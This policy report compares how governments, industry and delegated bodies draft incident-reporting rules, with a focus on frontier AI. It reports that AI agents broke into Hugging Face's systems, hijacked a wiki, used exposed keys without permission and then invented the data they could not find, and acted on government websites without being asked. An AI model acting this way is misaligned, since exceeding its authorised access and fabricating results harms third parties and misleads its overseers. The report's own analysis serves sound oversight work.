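Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) gives most of these dates. CISA's rule was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). It is expected to take effect in early 2027, nearly five years after Congress passed the law, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

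The delay came largely from disagreement over what the rule should cover. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports that CISA estimated its proposal would reach about 316,000 organisations. Companies objected to that breadth. According to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), they also objected that the definition of a reportable incident would flood CISA with minor reports, that CISA had done too little to align the rule with other agencies' requirements, and that the reports would gather too much sensitive information from victims. The companies had an obvious interest in a narrower rule, but some of their objections were good ones, since an agency learns little from reports it can't read.

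CISA has not yet published the rule, so it is not yet clear whether the extra time improved it. The comments exposed problems that the drafters had missed or underrated, but it seems unlikely that finding them required two and a half years.

Meanwhile, CISA quickly changed its form for incident reports, which are still mostly voluntary outside the federal government, and released the new version on 9 November 2026. The form's questions about attackers' methods use the vocabulary of ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques that the non-profit MITRE maintains. This shared vocabulary makes reports easier to compare. CISA needed no new rule for the change, and its use of MITRE's vocabulary fits the view that outside bodies are well suited to drafting data fields.

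A rule for frontier AI should be easier to write in some respects. It would cover perhaps a few dozen companies, so there would be less dispute over who is covered, and fewer overlapping requirements exist so far. The argument over what counts as a reportable incident would remain, and it may be worse for AI, because security specialists at least agree on what a breach of a computer system looks like. CIRCIA also suggests that the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadlines are optimistic, since Congress gave CISA about three and a half years and CISA overran by at least another year.

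### A faster order for automated driving

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety agency, issued Standing General Order 2021-01. It required more than 100 vehicle manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated-driving systems or the more common driver-assistance systems, which a human has to supervise. NHTSA already had statutory power to demand safety information from these companies, so it could skip the much longer process of publishing a proposed rule and waiting for comments.

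Originally, a crash triggered a report if the system had been in use at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash had a listed outcome, such as a death, a trip to hospital, an inflated air bag or a towed vehicle. The 30-second window ensured that a crash still counted if the system handed control back to the driver just before impact. Companies had one day from learning of a serious crash to report it, and ten days to send an update. They reported minor crashes of automated-driving systems monthly.

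NHTSA has amended its crash-reporting order three times, in August 2021, 2023 and 2025. The 2025 amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed, and of minor automated-driving crashes with $1,000 or less in property damage. An agency can evidently adjust thresholds within a few years of the first reports, whereas California's legislators would need to pass a new bill for each change.

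The data collected under the order are useful but uneven, and NHTSA warns against using them to rank manufacturers. The reports do not account for how many miles each company's vehicles drive, and a company whose cars send data back automatically learns of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. A manufacturer with better monitoring can therefore look more dangerous. AI developers would have the same problem, since the company that logs its agents' behaviour most closely will find the most incidents.

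NHTSA could act quickly because it already had the power to demand information and its reporting trigger was easy to judge. An AI agency might have neither advantage. Anyone can tell whether an air bag inflated, but people can disagree in good faith about whether a model was out of control. The order is therefore a good precedent for reporting visible harm but a weaker one for reporting control incidents.

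### What government drafting offers

The first argument for government drafting is accountability. Anyone can read SB 53, see that stolen model weights do not count as a reportable incident unless someone is hurt, and press a named legislator to change that. Members of Congress have already proposed a version without the injury requirement. If a standards committee had made the same choice in a technical annex, fewer people would have noticed, and it would be less clear whom to complain to.

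The accountability argument is weak if it relies on voters' attention, because hardly anyone will vote on the definition of a critical safety incident. Lawmaking is also not always open. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor negotiated its final terms with lawmakers over the following months. The accountability that remains is the power to overrule a drafter after a bad result becomes public. A government can also keep that power over an outside drafter if it approves the rules.

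Government can also compel organisations to comply. CIRCIA gives CISA the power to issue subpoenas, and the proposed rule would make organisations keep records of a reported incident for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). Such powers matter because companies can leave important facts out of their reports. In October 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's early reports under NHTSA's order left out the dragging. The company agreed in 2024 to pay $1.5 million to settle with the agency, and later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report.

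The agency that enforces a standard does not have to be the one that writes it. NHTSA could equally have penalised Cruise under a standard written by someone else, provided the law made that standard binding. The better argument for having one agency do both is that an agency that receives reports learns where its definitions fail. NHTSA's amendments are some evidence of this, although they also reflect lobbying.

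However a reporting law is drafted, an agency can demand records of an incident only if it suspects that one took place, and AI incidents inside a company are not publicly visible the way a crash on a public road is. California's whistleblower protections help by barring a frontier developer from punishing employees who handle safety risks for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act.

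An American agency must also answer significant objections to a proposed rule, and a court can strike down the final rule if it doesn't. A private standards body has no such legal duty unless the legislature includes one in the delegation. In the CIRCIA rulemaking, for example, CISA received objections and seems to have changed its plans in response.

Public comment makes it harder for an agency to ignore a problem, but it does not ensure that the agency hears from everyone who has one. The people who comment are mostly those who would have to file the reports. The people an incident might harm are harder to organise, and for frontier AI they could be almost anyone. Some of the influence also comes late and out of public view. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the White House review of CIRCIA's final rule as a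 last-minute chance for interested parties to engage.

### Expertise, delay and changes of government

The most common objection to government drafters is that they know too little about the technology. WRFA-LP's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that New York appointed DIGIT's first full-time employee in September 2026, about three months before the RAISE Act takes effect, although the department that houses DIGIT already had specialists in cybersecurity and AI working on the law. California sends its reports to an office that mainly handles fires, floods and earthquakes. An engineer involved in drafting the FRONTIER Act might have questioned its undefined term "loss of control" and its one-way computing threshold.

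Governments can buy expertise, though, and New York's RAISE Act charges the costs of running its scheme to large frontier developers. The office's reporting portal is already open, and the state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In Congress, an earlier draft by the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsors would have authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI systems, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Moran's bill would instead obtain expertise through consultation.

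Money and consultation solve only part of the problem, since even a well-staffed agency would still depend on companies to show it their logs.

Delay is a more serious objection to agency rules than to statutes. SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it, because it already contained the definitions. CIRCIA, enacted in 2022, has yet to bind anyone, because Congress made the reporting duty wait for an agency rule. Legislators could avoid that wait by listing a few unmistakable incidents in the statute, requiring companies to report them immediately after enactment, and letting an agency extend or refine the list later. Theft of model weights would be an obvious first entry. Companies would report these incidents while debate over the harder categories continued, and the agency could learn from the reports. The list would have to be narrow enough for companies to apply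 without further rules, so it would miss some serious events until the agency extended it.

A change of government can undo what an agency has built. In December 2024, Reuters reported that Donald Trump's transition team had recommended scrapping an NHTSA crash-reporting requirement that Tesla opposed. NHTSA kept the order but relaxed it six months later. Some of the changes were reasonable, since companies that must report within a day barely know what happened. But an agency that can issue an order without public comment can weaken it just as easily. The FRONTIER Act would make this risk more serious for AI because it would bar states from adding their own requirements, leaving no state regulator to take over if the federal agency lost interest in incident reports.

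Fixing the reporting trigger in a statute gives some protection, because a new administration cannot repeal it alone. The administration can still decline to enforce the statute, or leave the office that reads the reports without staff. Outside drafters would be only partly insulated from the same pressures, because officials would still have to approve their rules. An administration that wanted broader reporting could not amend the statute alone either, so a definition as narrow as California's would be equally hard to widen.

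## Rules written by industry

A company can set its own criteria for reporting incidents, agree on common criteria with competitors through an association, or draft a law for a legislature to pass. AI companies in the United States are doing all three. Their own criteria matter most for now, because a developer that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, published in September 2026, explains that existing American duties mostly depend on a further problem, such as a data breach, harm to consumers or an effect on investors.

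### Criteria that each company sets for itself

By late 2025, the leading American developers had promised governments little about incidents. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. It did find two promises to notify governments about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic would tell a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than those of the company's second safety level. Google DeepMind would "aim to share" information with authorities if a model's capabilities posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Neither promise covered misbehavior by a model whose capabilities fell below these thresholds. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that contained its promise.

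OpenAI went further on 16 September 2026, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The framework defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, which is much broader than California's "critical safety incident". Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then investigate and decide whether to publish it.

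The framework's deadlines depend on how much investigation a case needs. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. This category would have included OpenAI's most serious known incident, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Complex cases take longer to understand, and OpenAI may need to warn a victim before it tells the public. A short first report with later additions, as in Representative Moran's bill, would allow for both without leaving the deadline open.

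OpenAI wrote the framework after a dispute over an event it had not disclosed. In spring 2026, its agents hijacked a dormant German wiki. OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting in NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. The company later said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It then promised criteria for unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach.

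The wiki episode shows how much a company's own categories can determine what outsiders learn, and how quickly a company can widen them, since OpenAI published the framework within weeks of the Reuters story. The first six reports included fairly embarrassing material. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that used exposed access keys without permission to look for earnings figures, failed to find them, and then made them up. OpenAI cautioned that the six cases were not a full account and did not show how often models misbehave.

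Companies also judge severity for themselves. When Anthropic disclosed its models' unintended actions on government websites in October, it sorted them into four types and said they had had "minimal real-world impact", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The Super Intelligence Force described the same disclosure as concerning "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Both descriptions may be accurate. These events would be reportable under a threshold based on unauthorised use but not under one based on damage, so the choice of criterion matters more than the level at which the threshold is set.

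### Common rules through an association

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that the leading developers support. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety information with one another, and Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks.
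- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking or autonomous action.

The agreement is voluntary, and members may use the information they receive only for safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or planning for incidents. The Forum also built legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and keep these exchanges between competitors within antitrust law.

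Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks by February 2026, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum planned to try the arrangement with non-member developers. In May it was still working on that and exploring how to share information with governments. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, listed the same six members to a congressional subcommittee in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

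The agreement does not require member companies to tell any government about an incident. Its categories also fit attacks on models better than actions by models. A control incident would probably qualify only if it revealed a vulnerability or a worrying degree of autonomy. The Forum says sharing has led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot check this.

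*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar exchange with more recipients. Developers would receive safety information only if they contributed some, which would give them a reason to take part. Government bodies and independent experts would also receive it, and the experts would advise on what developers should report. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind, so including outsiders had some support within industry.

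In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum also asks that mandatory reporting use precise definitions tied to thresholds or categories of harm, and that the companies that must report have a say in writing them. It argues that broad definitions would make serious events hard to find among trivial ones, and that vague ones would produce reports that nobody can compare. It also warns against setting deadlines on the assumption that a company has already found the root cause. The troubles of CISA's cyber rule lend some support to these arguments.

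The Forum's position on near misses is harder to accept. It would leave most of them to voluntary sharing, so that a broad reporting duty does not discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Under the Forum's current membership and rules, six companies would learn from one another's near misses while the government might hear of none. The Forum also objects to schemes in which sharing information with other companies triggers a duty to report it. Drafters can meet this objection by making the duty depend on the event, whether or not the company has shared it.

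### A company drafts the law

Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. The company confirmed this the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

Under the draft, frontier developers would report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would periodically assess each developer and its models. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives no comparable deadline for the developers' own reports. For coverage, it refers to a framework Anthropic published in June. Under that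 framework, the rules would reach a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion.

Press coverage concentrated on a different threshold, the one for blocking a model. The government could do this only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and no other agency could suspend a model. The trigger for incident reports is separate, and a drafter could set it far lower.

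Anthropic's draft bill would override state and local rules on public disclosure of risks, third-party audits and the reporting of critical incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. That would displace the reporting parts of California's SB 53, and presumably those of New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic supported SB 53 in September 2025 but said at the time that it would prefer federal rules, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. In June 2026 the company wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law".

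The dispute is about whether this draft is strong enough to justify replacing state law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it stronger than that act in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted that it was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would remove. The FRONTIER Act would also override state reporting rules, so the comparison between the two depends mainly on what each would replace them with.

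On 9 September 2026, OpenAI also called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. A week later it described its misalignment framework as a first step towards industry-wide standards. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. OpenAI therefore accepts mandatory rules but hopes to supply much of their content. A company can also propose a new drafter instead of proposing the text of the rules, as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has done.

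Congress can amend a company's draft bill in public before it binds anyone, which is one advantage over a voluntary framework. But members with few technical staff may adopt the company's definitions largely unchanged.

### How the oil industry wrote its own reporting standard

These AI texts are all too new to show how well industry-written rules work in practice. One oil industry standard is old enough, and a federal agency assessed it twice, ten years apart.

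On 23 March 2005 a tower at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled during start-up. Flammable liquid escaped through a drum open to the air, then ignited. The explosions killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents but does not regulate companies, found that BP and the rest of the industry had judged safety largely by personal injuries such as slips, trips and falls. Those figures are of little use for predicting an explosion. BP had collected some data that could have given a warning, but had not used it systematically.

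In 2007 the Board recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, and the United Steelworkers union write a standard together for measuring and reporting process safety, meaning the prevention of major leaks, fires and explosions. It wanted government, environmental groups and scientists on the committee too. API published the result in April 2010 as Recommended Practice 754, or API RP 754. The standard has four tiers:

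| Tier | What it counts | Who sees the figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Events with the most serious consequences, judged by harm to people, the size of the release and cost | The public |
| 2 | Events with lesser consequences of the same kinds | The public |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Mainly the site itself |
| 4 | Failures in how the site manages safety | Mainly the site itself |

For a leak that hurts nobody and costs little, the tier depends on the amount released. The standard sets threshold quantities, which since the third edition in 2021 have been based partly on an international system for classifying chemicals by hazard. Companies convert Tier 1 and Tier 2 events into rates per hour worked so that large and small refineries can be compared.

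The union joined 10 of the committee's 11 meetings and calls over about two years and hosted a meeting, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. On 4 August 2009 it withdrew in protest at the balance of votes between management and everyone else. IndustriALL's *Steelworkers Say US Oil Industry Tainting Safety-Practice Standards* (2009) adds that the union thought the industry was not serious about transparency, overtime or contract labour. API continued without the union and published eight months later.

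The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's first assessment of the standard, in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, was mixed. It praised the standard for providing a useful framework, for requiring participating companies to publish Tier 1 and Tier 2 events, and for counting contractors, who can make up half the workforce and often work during dangerous periods such as start-ups. Excluding contractors would have made companies' figures look better, so the committee did not always choose the narrower definition.

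But the Board found nine serious shortcomings, several of which bear directly on AI:

- **Events left uncounted:** The standard missed a probably sizable number of events that could predict serious failures, including leaks that stayed below the thresholds because control systems had worked.
- **Too few events to learn from:** Tier 1 and Tier 2 events were probably too rare to measure the safety of a single site, and of many or even most companies. The standard did not address this statistical problem.
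- **Weak early warnings:** Tiers 3 and 4 had no standard definitions that would allow comparison between sites, and only vague requirements for publication.
- **Unbalanced committee:** Industry dominated it even before the union left. It had no regulators, community leaders, environmental groups or statisticians.
- **Little protection for staff:** The standard did not clearly forbid reprisals against employees who reported near misses.

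The Board concluded that regulators might need a role in choosing and reporting the indicators. It kept its recommendation open, hoping the next revision would fix the problems.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board closed the recommendation in October 2022, fifteen years after making it. By then the third edition had made severity weighting compulsory, added detail on causes and provided for chemical plants outside the oil industry. The Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) accepts that the committee had met the American National Standards Institute's requirements for openness, balance, consensus and due process. It also finds that the committee never had the diverse membership the Board had asked for, although API had invited broad participation. A committee can evidently meet a formal requirement for balance even when most of the people an accident would hurt have no representative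 on it.

API RP 754 gave the industry a common way to count and publish serious events, which it had lacked before 2005. The Board's two assessments do not establish whether refineries became safer as a result.

### Expertise and speed against the incentive to leave events out

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. Kolt and colleagues describe an "inherent information deficit" between industry and government, and point out that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. But writing a reporting standard takes more than technical expertise. The refinery committee knew how leaks happen, yet the Board faulted it for ignoring whether its figures would be statistically meaningful.

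Developers can also miss their own incidents. Anthropic used an AI agent to search 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had reached outside systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Anthropic found a fourth only later, while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

How quickly industry can write rules depends on how many companies have to agree. OpenAI wrote criteria for itself in weeks. The oil industry took three years from the Board's recommendation to a published standard, while CISA took about two years to publish a proposed rule under CIRCIA. An industry committee that includes unions and the public may be no faster than an agency at producing a first text. Leaving them out saves time, but the committee then misses the objections they would have raised.

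Companies have a motive to define embarrassing events out of scope, but a narrow definition doesn't prove that they acted on it. The refinery committee may have left out small leaks because sites could not count them consistently. Government drafters write narrow definitions too. California's legislature set the state's reporting threshold, and state officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet it, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

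Comparing the events a company reports with those it records would provide better evidence. Such records already exist. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* cites an Axios report that the two companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of problematic actions by models, many of them not public. Most are not known to have caused harm, so a low reporting rate alone would be weak evidence that the industry's definition is too narrow. An independent auditor could draw a random sample of recorded events and classify them under both the industry's definition and a broader one. If the events that met only the broader definition were mostly trivial, the industry's definition would look reasonable. It would look self-serving if those events were as dangerous as the reported ones but more embarrassing, for instance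 because they had affected a customer or a government.

Outsiders can run a cruder check on the incidents they discover themselves by asking whether the company already knew about each one and whether it stayed silent because the event fell outside its criteria. The German wiki case meets both conditions, but Anthropic's fourth case fails the first because the company had missed it. A few such cases cannot show how common the problem is, since outsiders find only the incidents that leave public traces.

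If a reporting threshold is a number, an unusual cluster of events just below it would also be suspicious. This test works for refineries, which can estimate how much of a chemical escaped, and would work for AI incidents measured by users affected or money lost. It would not work for a threshold defined by a phrase such as "loss of control". In that case, the best evidence would be the drafting record: who proposed each exclusion, what reason they gave, and whether the proposal followed an incident that the new wording would have kept private.

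All but the last of these checks require companies to record which events they decided not to report, and why. Companies have little reason to impose that duty on themselves, so a government that lets industry draft the definition should first write the record-keeping duty into law.

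## Delegation to a certified body whose rules the government approves

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is the most developed American example of a delegated body. It drafts reliability standards for the electricity grid under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). In 2018, FERC ordered NERC to widen its standard for reporting cyber incidents, after companies had reported nothing under it for two years. The standard is therefore a good test of whether a government can get better reports from rules it does not write.

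Utilities set up NERC in 1968 and for decades followed its standards voluntarily. In August 2003 a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that utilities had broken several of those standards. Congress responded in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The section made compliance mandatory and gave FERC the power to approve the standards.

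### From certification to enforcement

Section 215 allows FERC to certify a single organisation as the drafter. The applicant has to show that it can develop and enforce standards that keep the grid adequately reliable. Its own rules must also:

- make it independent of the companies that own, operate and use the grid, while giving them a fair say in choosing its directors
- share its costs fairly among electricity users
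- set fair procedures for imposing penalties
- provide public notice, a chance to comment and a balance of interests when it drafts standards
- commit it to seeking recognition in Canada and Mexico.

FERC certified NERC on 20 July 2006 and reassesses its performance every five years.

Anyone may ask NERC for a new or amended standard by submitting a form that explains why it is needed. NERC's Standards Committee decides whether to accept the request and appoints a drafting team. Most of the team's members work for companies that will have to comply with the standard. The team publishes drafts for comment and then puts them to a ballot.

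Voters register in one of ten segments, which include transmission owners, large electricity users and government bodies. Under NERC's long-standing rules, a standard passes if at least three-quarters of the ballot pool takes part and two-thirds of the weighted vote is in favour. The weighting prevents a segment with many members from dominating the rest, but the industry as a whole can still outvote everyone else because companies that own, run or trade on the grid fill most of the segments. The procedure may be changing, as RTO Insider's *PRC-023-6* (2026) reports that one of NERC's technical committees was preparing for a more prominent role in developing standards.

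If the ballot succeeds, NERC's board of trustees adopts the standard and NERC files it with FERC. FERC may approve the standard if it finds it "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". It must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, except on the standard's effect on competition. If FERC disapproves all or part of a standard, it must send the standard back to NERC. FERC can also start the process by ordering NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter.

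NERC and six regional bodies check compliance and can impose penalties, which FERC may review. FERC can also enforce a standard on its own. Enforcement is routine. Five cybersecurity standards accounted for more than 800 cases of non-compliance in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). Georgia Power agreed to pay $175,000 in a case about other standards.

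### What FERC may not do

Under Section 215, FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to submit one on a given subject, but it cannot draft or edit one itself. If FERC objects to a single sentence, it can send the standard back, or approve it and order NERC to submit an amendment later.

In 2007, FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted and ordered improvements to 56 of those 83. Many of the submitted standards were based on NERC's earlier voluntary ones, so the first binding standards applied less than a year after NERC's certification. A new body with no existing standards could not expect to move as quickly.

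A regulator's power to order a standard is weak if the industry can vote the standard down. The industry did this with a standard on rating the capacity of grid equipment, and in 2010 FERC told NERC to change its procedures. NERC's trustees can now complete a standard that FERC has ordered even if the ballot fails. They first used this power in August 2024, for a standard on solar, wind and battery plants.

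### A reporting standard that produced no reports

NERC's cyber-incident standard at the time, CIP-008-5, defined a cyber incident broadly enough to include attempted attacks, but a company had to report one only if the incident had "compromised or disrupted one or more reliability tasks", meaning the jobs that keep the grid running. The company had one hour to notify the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which NERC operates, after determining that the incident was reportable.

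Companies reported no such incidents in 2015 or 2016. FERC compared this record with two others in its *Cyber Security Incident Reporting Reliability Standards* (Order No. 848, 2018). A separate Department of Energy form recorded four cyber incidents in 2016, two suspected attacks and two actual ones. A Department of Homeland Security team responded to 59 in the energy sector that year, though this figure included oil and gas. NERC had already warned that an absence of reportable incidents did not mean the risk was low, and had recommended counting incidents that had no consequences but might precede more serious ones.

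FERC proposed a wider reporting trigger in December 2017. Several utilities and trade associations replied that mandatory reports would take staff away from voluntary schemes for sharing threat information. The transmission company ITC pointed out that any system with a public internet address receives a steady stream of phishing emails and attempted break-ins, almost none of which could succeed. EnergySec, a non-profit that works on the industry's cybersecurity, objected that what counts as an attempted compromise is "highly subjective" and would be hard to define in a standard.

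FERC went ahead on 19 July 2018. Another standard already required grid companies to log failed logins and blocked access attempts, which is the kind of record-keeping duty the previous section recommended for AI developers. FERC concluded that reporting some of these events would add little work.

### What the order fixed and what it left to the drafters

In Order No. 848, FERC divided the drafting roughly as proposed in the second section of this report. FERC decided that the reporting duty had to cover attempted as well as successful attacks. It also chose the systems it covered, which were the electronic perimeter around important grid computers and the firewalls, login servers and similar equipment that control or monitor access to them. Each report had to describe the attack's effect on operations, its method and how far the attacker got. Copies would go to the Department of Homeland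 Security, and NERC would publish an anonymised summary every year. FERC did not ask to receive the individual reports itself.

NERC's drafters had to decide how serious an attempted compromise must be before a company reports it, and set deadlines based on each incident's severity. FERC gave some guidance on the reporting threshold by describing an attempted compromise as an unauthorised access attempt "or other confirmed suspicious activity". It thought the drafting process was the best place to weigh differing technical opinions on where to set the threshold.

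The resulting standard, CIP-008-6, differs from its predecessor as follows:

| | CIP-008-5 | CIP-008-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident that compromised or disrupted a reliability task | Compromise or disruption of a system that performs a reliability task, its electronic perimeter or its access controls; or an attempt to compromise such systems |
| Clock | One hour from determining that the incident is reportable | One hour from that determination for a compromise or disruption; the end of the next calendar day for an attempt; seven days for updates |
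| Required contents | No minimum fields | Effect on operations, method of attack, level of intrusion |
| Recipient | E-ISAC | E-ISAC and CISA, which took over the Homeland Security role |

In both versions, the time limit starts when the company makes its own determination. If a company never decides whether a run of failed logins was an attempt to compromise its systems, the time limit never starts.

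FERC gave NERC six months from 1 October 2018, when the order took effect, and NERC met the deadline. NERC's trustees adopted the new standard on 7 February 2019. According to NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025), NERC filed the standard on 7 March 2019, FERC approved it on 20 June 2019, and companies had to comply from 1 January 2021.

The drafting took less than eight months from the order, and the whole process took about two and a half years, more than half of which was time for companies to prepare. CISA has taken over four and a half years to get its own cyber-reporting rule as far as White House review. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CISA, because NERC was amending an existing standard for companies it already supervised, while CISA had to decide from scratch whom to cover.

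### Seventeen reports in five years

The wider trigger produced very few reports:

| Year | Reports under the cyber-incident standard |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 |
| 2016 | 0 |
| 2021 | 2 |
| 2022 | 8 |
| 2023 | 3 |
| 2024 | 3 |
| 2025 | 1 |

The 2025 figure comes from RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026). All 16 reports from 2021 to 2024 concerned attempts, so companies would not have had to file any of them under the old trigger. The change therefore added some information, but not much. FERC estimated in 2026 that about 400 companies would have to update their documents for the latest version of this standard and similar standards. If the reporting duty covers roughly that many, fewer than one company in a hundred files a report in an average year.

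The reports look useful. In 2024 one company described 20 alerts about failed logins from internet addresses in Wyoming and Florida. The logins used the same username, which suggested a single attacker. Another company's report covered two attacks about a month apart, and NERC thought the first might have been a precursor to the second. But NERC said 16 reports were too few to establish any trend in attack methods.

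Within a year of the standard taking effect, NERC began investigating the low numbers by sending questionnaires to about 30 companies and reviewing its earlier compliance checks. NERC's *CIP-008-6 Effectiveness Study Summary* (2022) found that most companies had good detection tools and trained staff, but that the standard let them use subjective criteria to define an attempt to compromise. CIP-008-6 requires each company to write its own criteria. FERC had left the reporting threshold to NERC's drafters, who left much of the decision to the companies that would have to report.

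The companies' discretion may not explain all of the shortfall. NERC supported the new trigger partly because the protected perimeters should see little outside traffic, so genuine attempts may be rare. The questionnaire was also small and voluntary. An audit of unreported events, like the one the previous section suggested for AI companies, could show how much of the shortfall comes from discretion, since grid companies must already keep the logs.

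FERC approved the standard, CIP-008-6, with this gap in it. In 2018 FERC had not expected the threshold for attempts to need changing, because it thought its own description was general enough to last. It may well have been, but CIP-008-6 did not make that description a minimum that every company had to apply.

NERC has been trying to close the gap since 2022 through *Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold*, and it appointed drafters in July 2023. According to NERC's *2022 05 DT Mtg Notes February 12 2025* (2025), their work still did not fully provide the minimum threshold the project was meant to supply, and they were considering a table of reportable events instead. NERC's *Meeting Notes Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold Drafting Team* (2025) record that a meeting that August lacked a quorum. The following month NERC advertised for more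 drafters, and its *Standards Announcement Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold* (2025) described the project as not a high priority at the time.

### The mechanism in 2025 and 2026

When FERC orders NERC to change its standards, affected companies have two chances to object. FERC has to justify the order in public, much as it would justify a rule of its own, and NERC's drafters then hold a separate consultation. In Order No. 912, issued in September 2025, FERC (2025) told NERC to strengthen its standards on the risk that suppliers introduce compromised equipment or software. FERC had proposed a 12-month deadline but allowed 18 months, so NERC's text is due in March 2027. After written comments and a public workshop, FERC also dropped a proposal to make grid companies verify the information that suppliers give them.

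In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved 11 revised cybersecurity standards in Order No. 919, including a new version of the incident-reporting standard, CIP-008-7.1. The revisions let grid companies use virtualisation (running several software-based computers on shared hardware). As part of that technical update, they also change the definitions of a cyber incident and a reportable one. NERC's drafters were still working separately on the threshold for reporting attempted attacks more than a year after NERC filed these texts.

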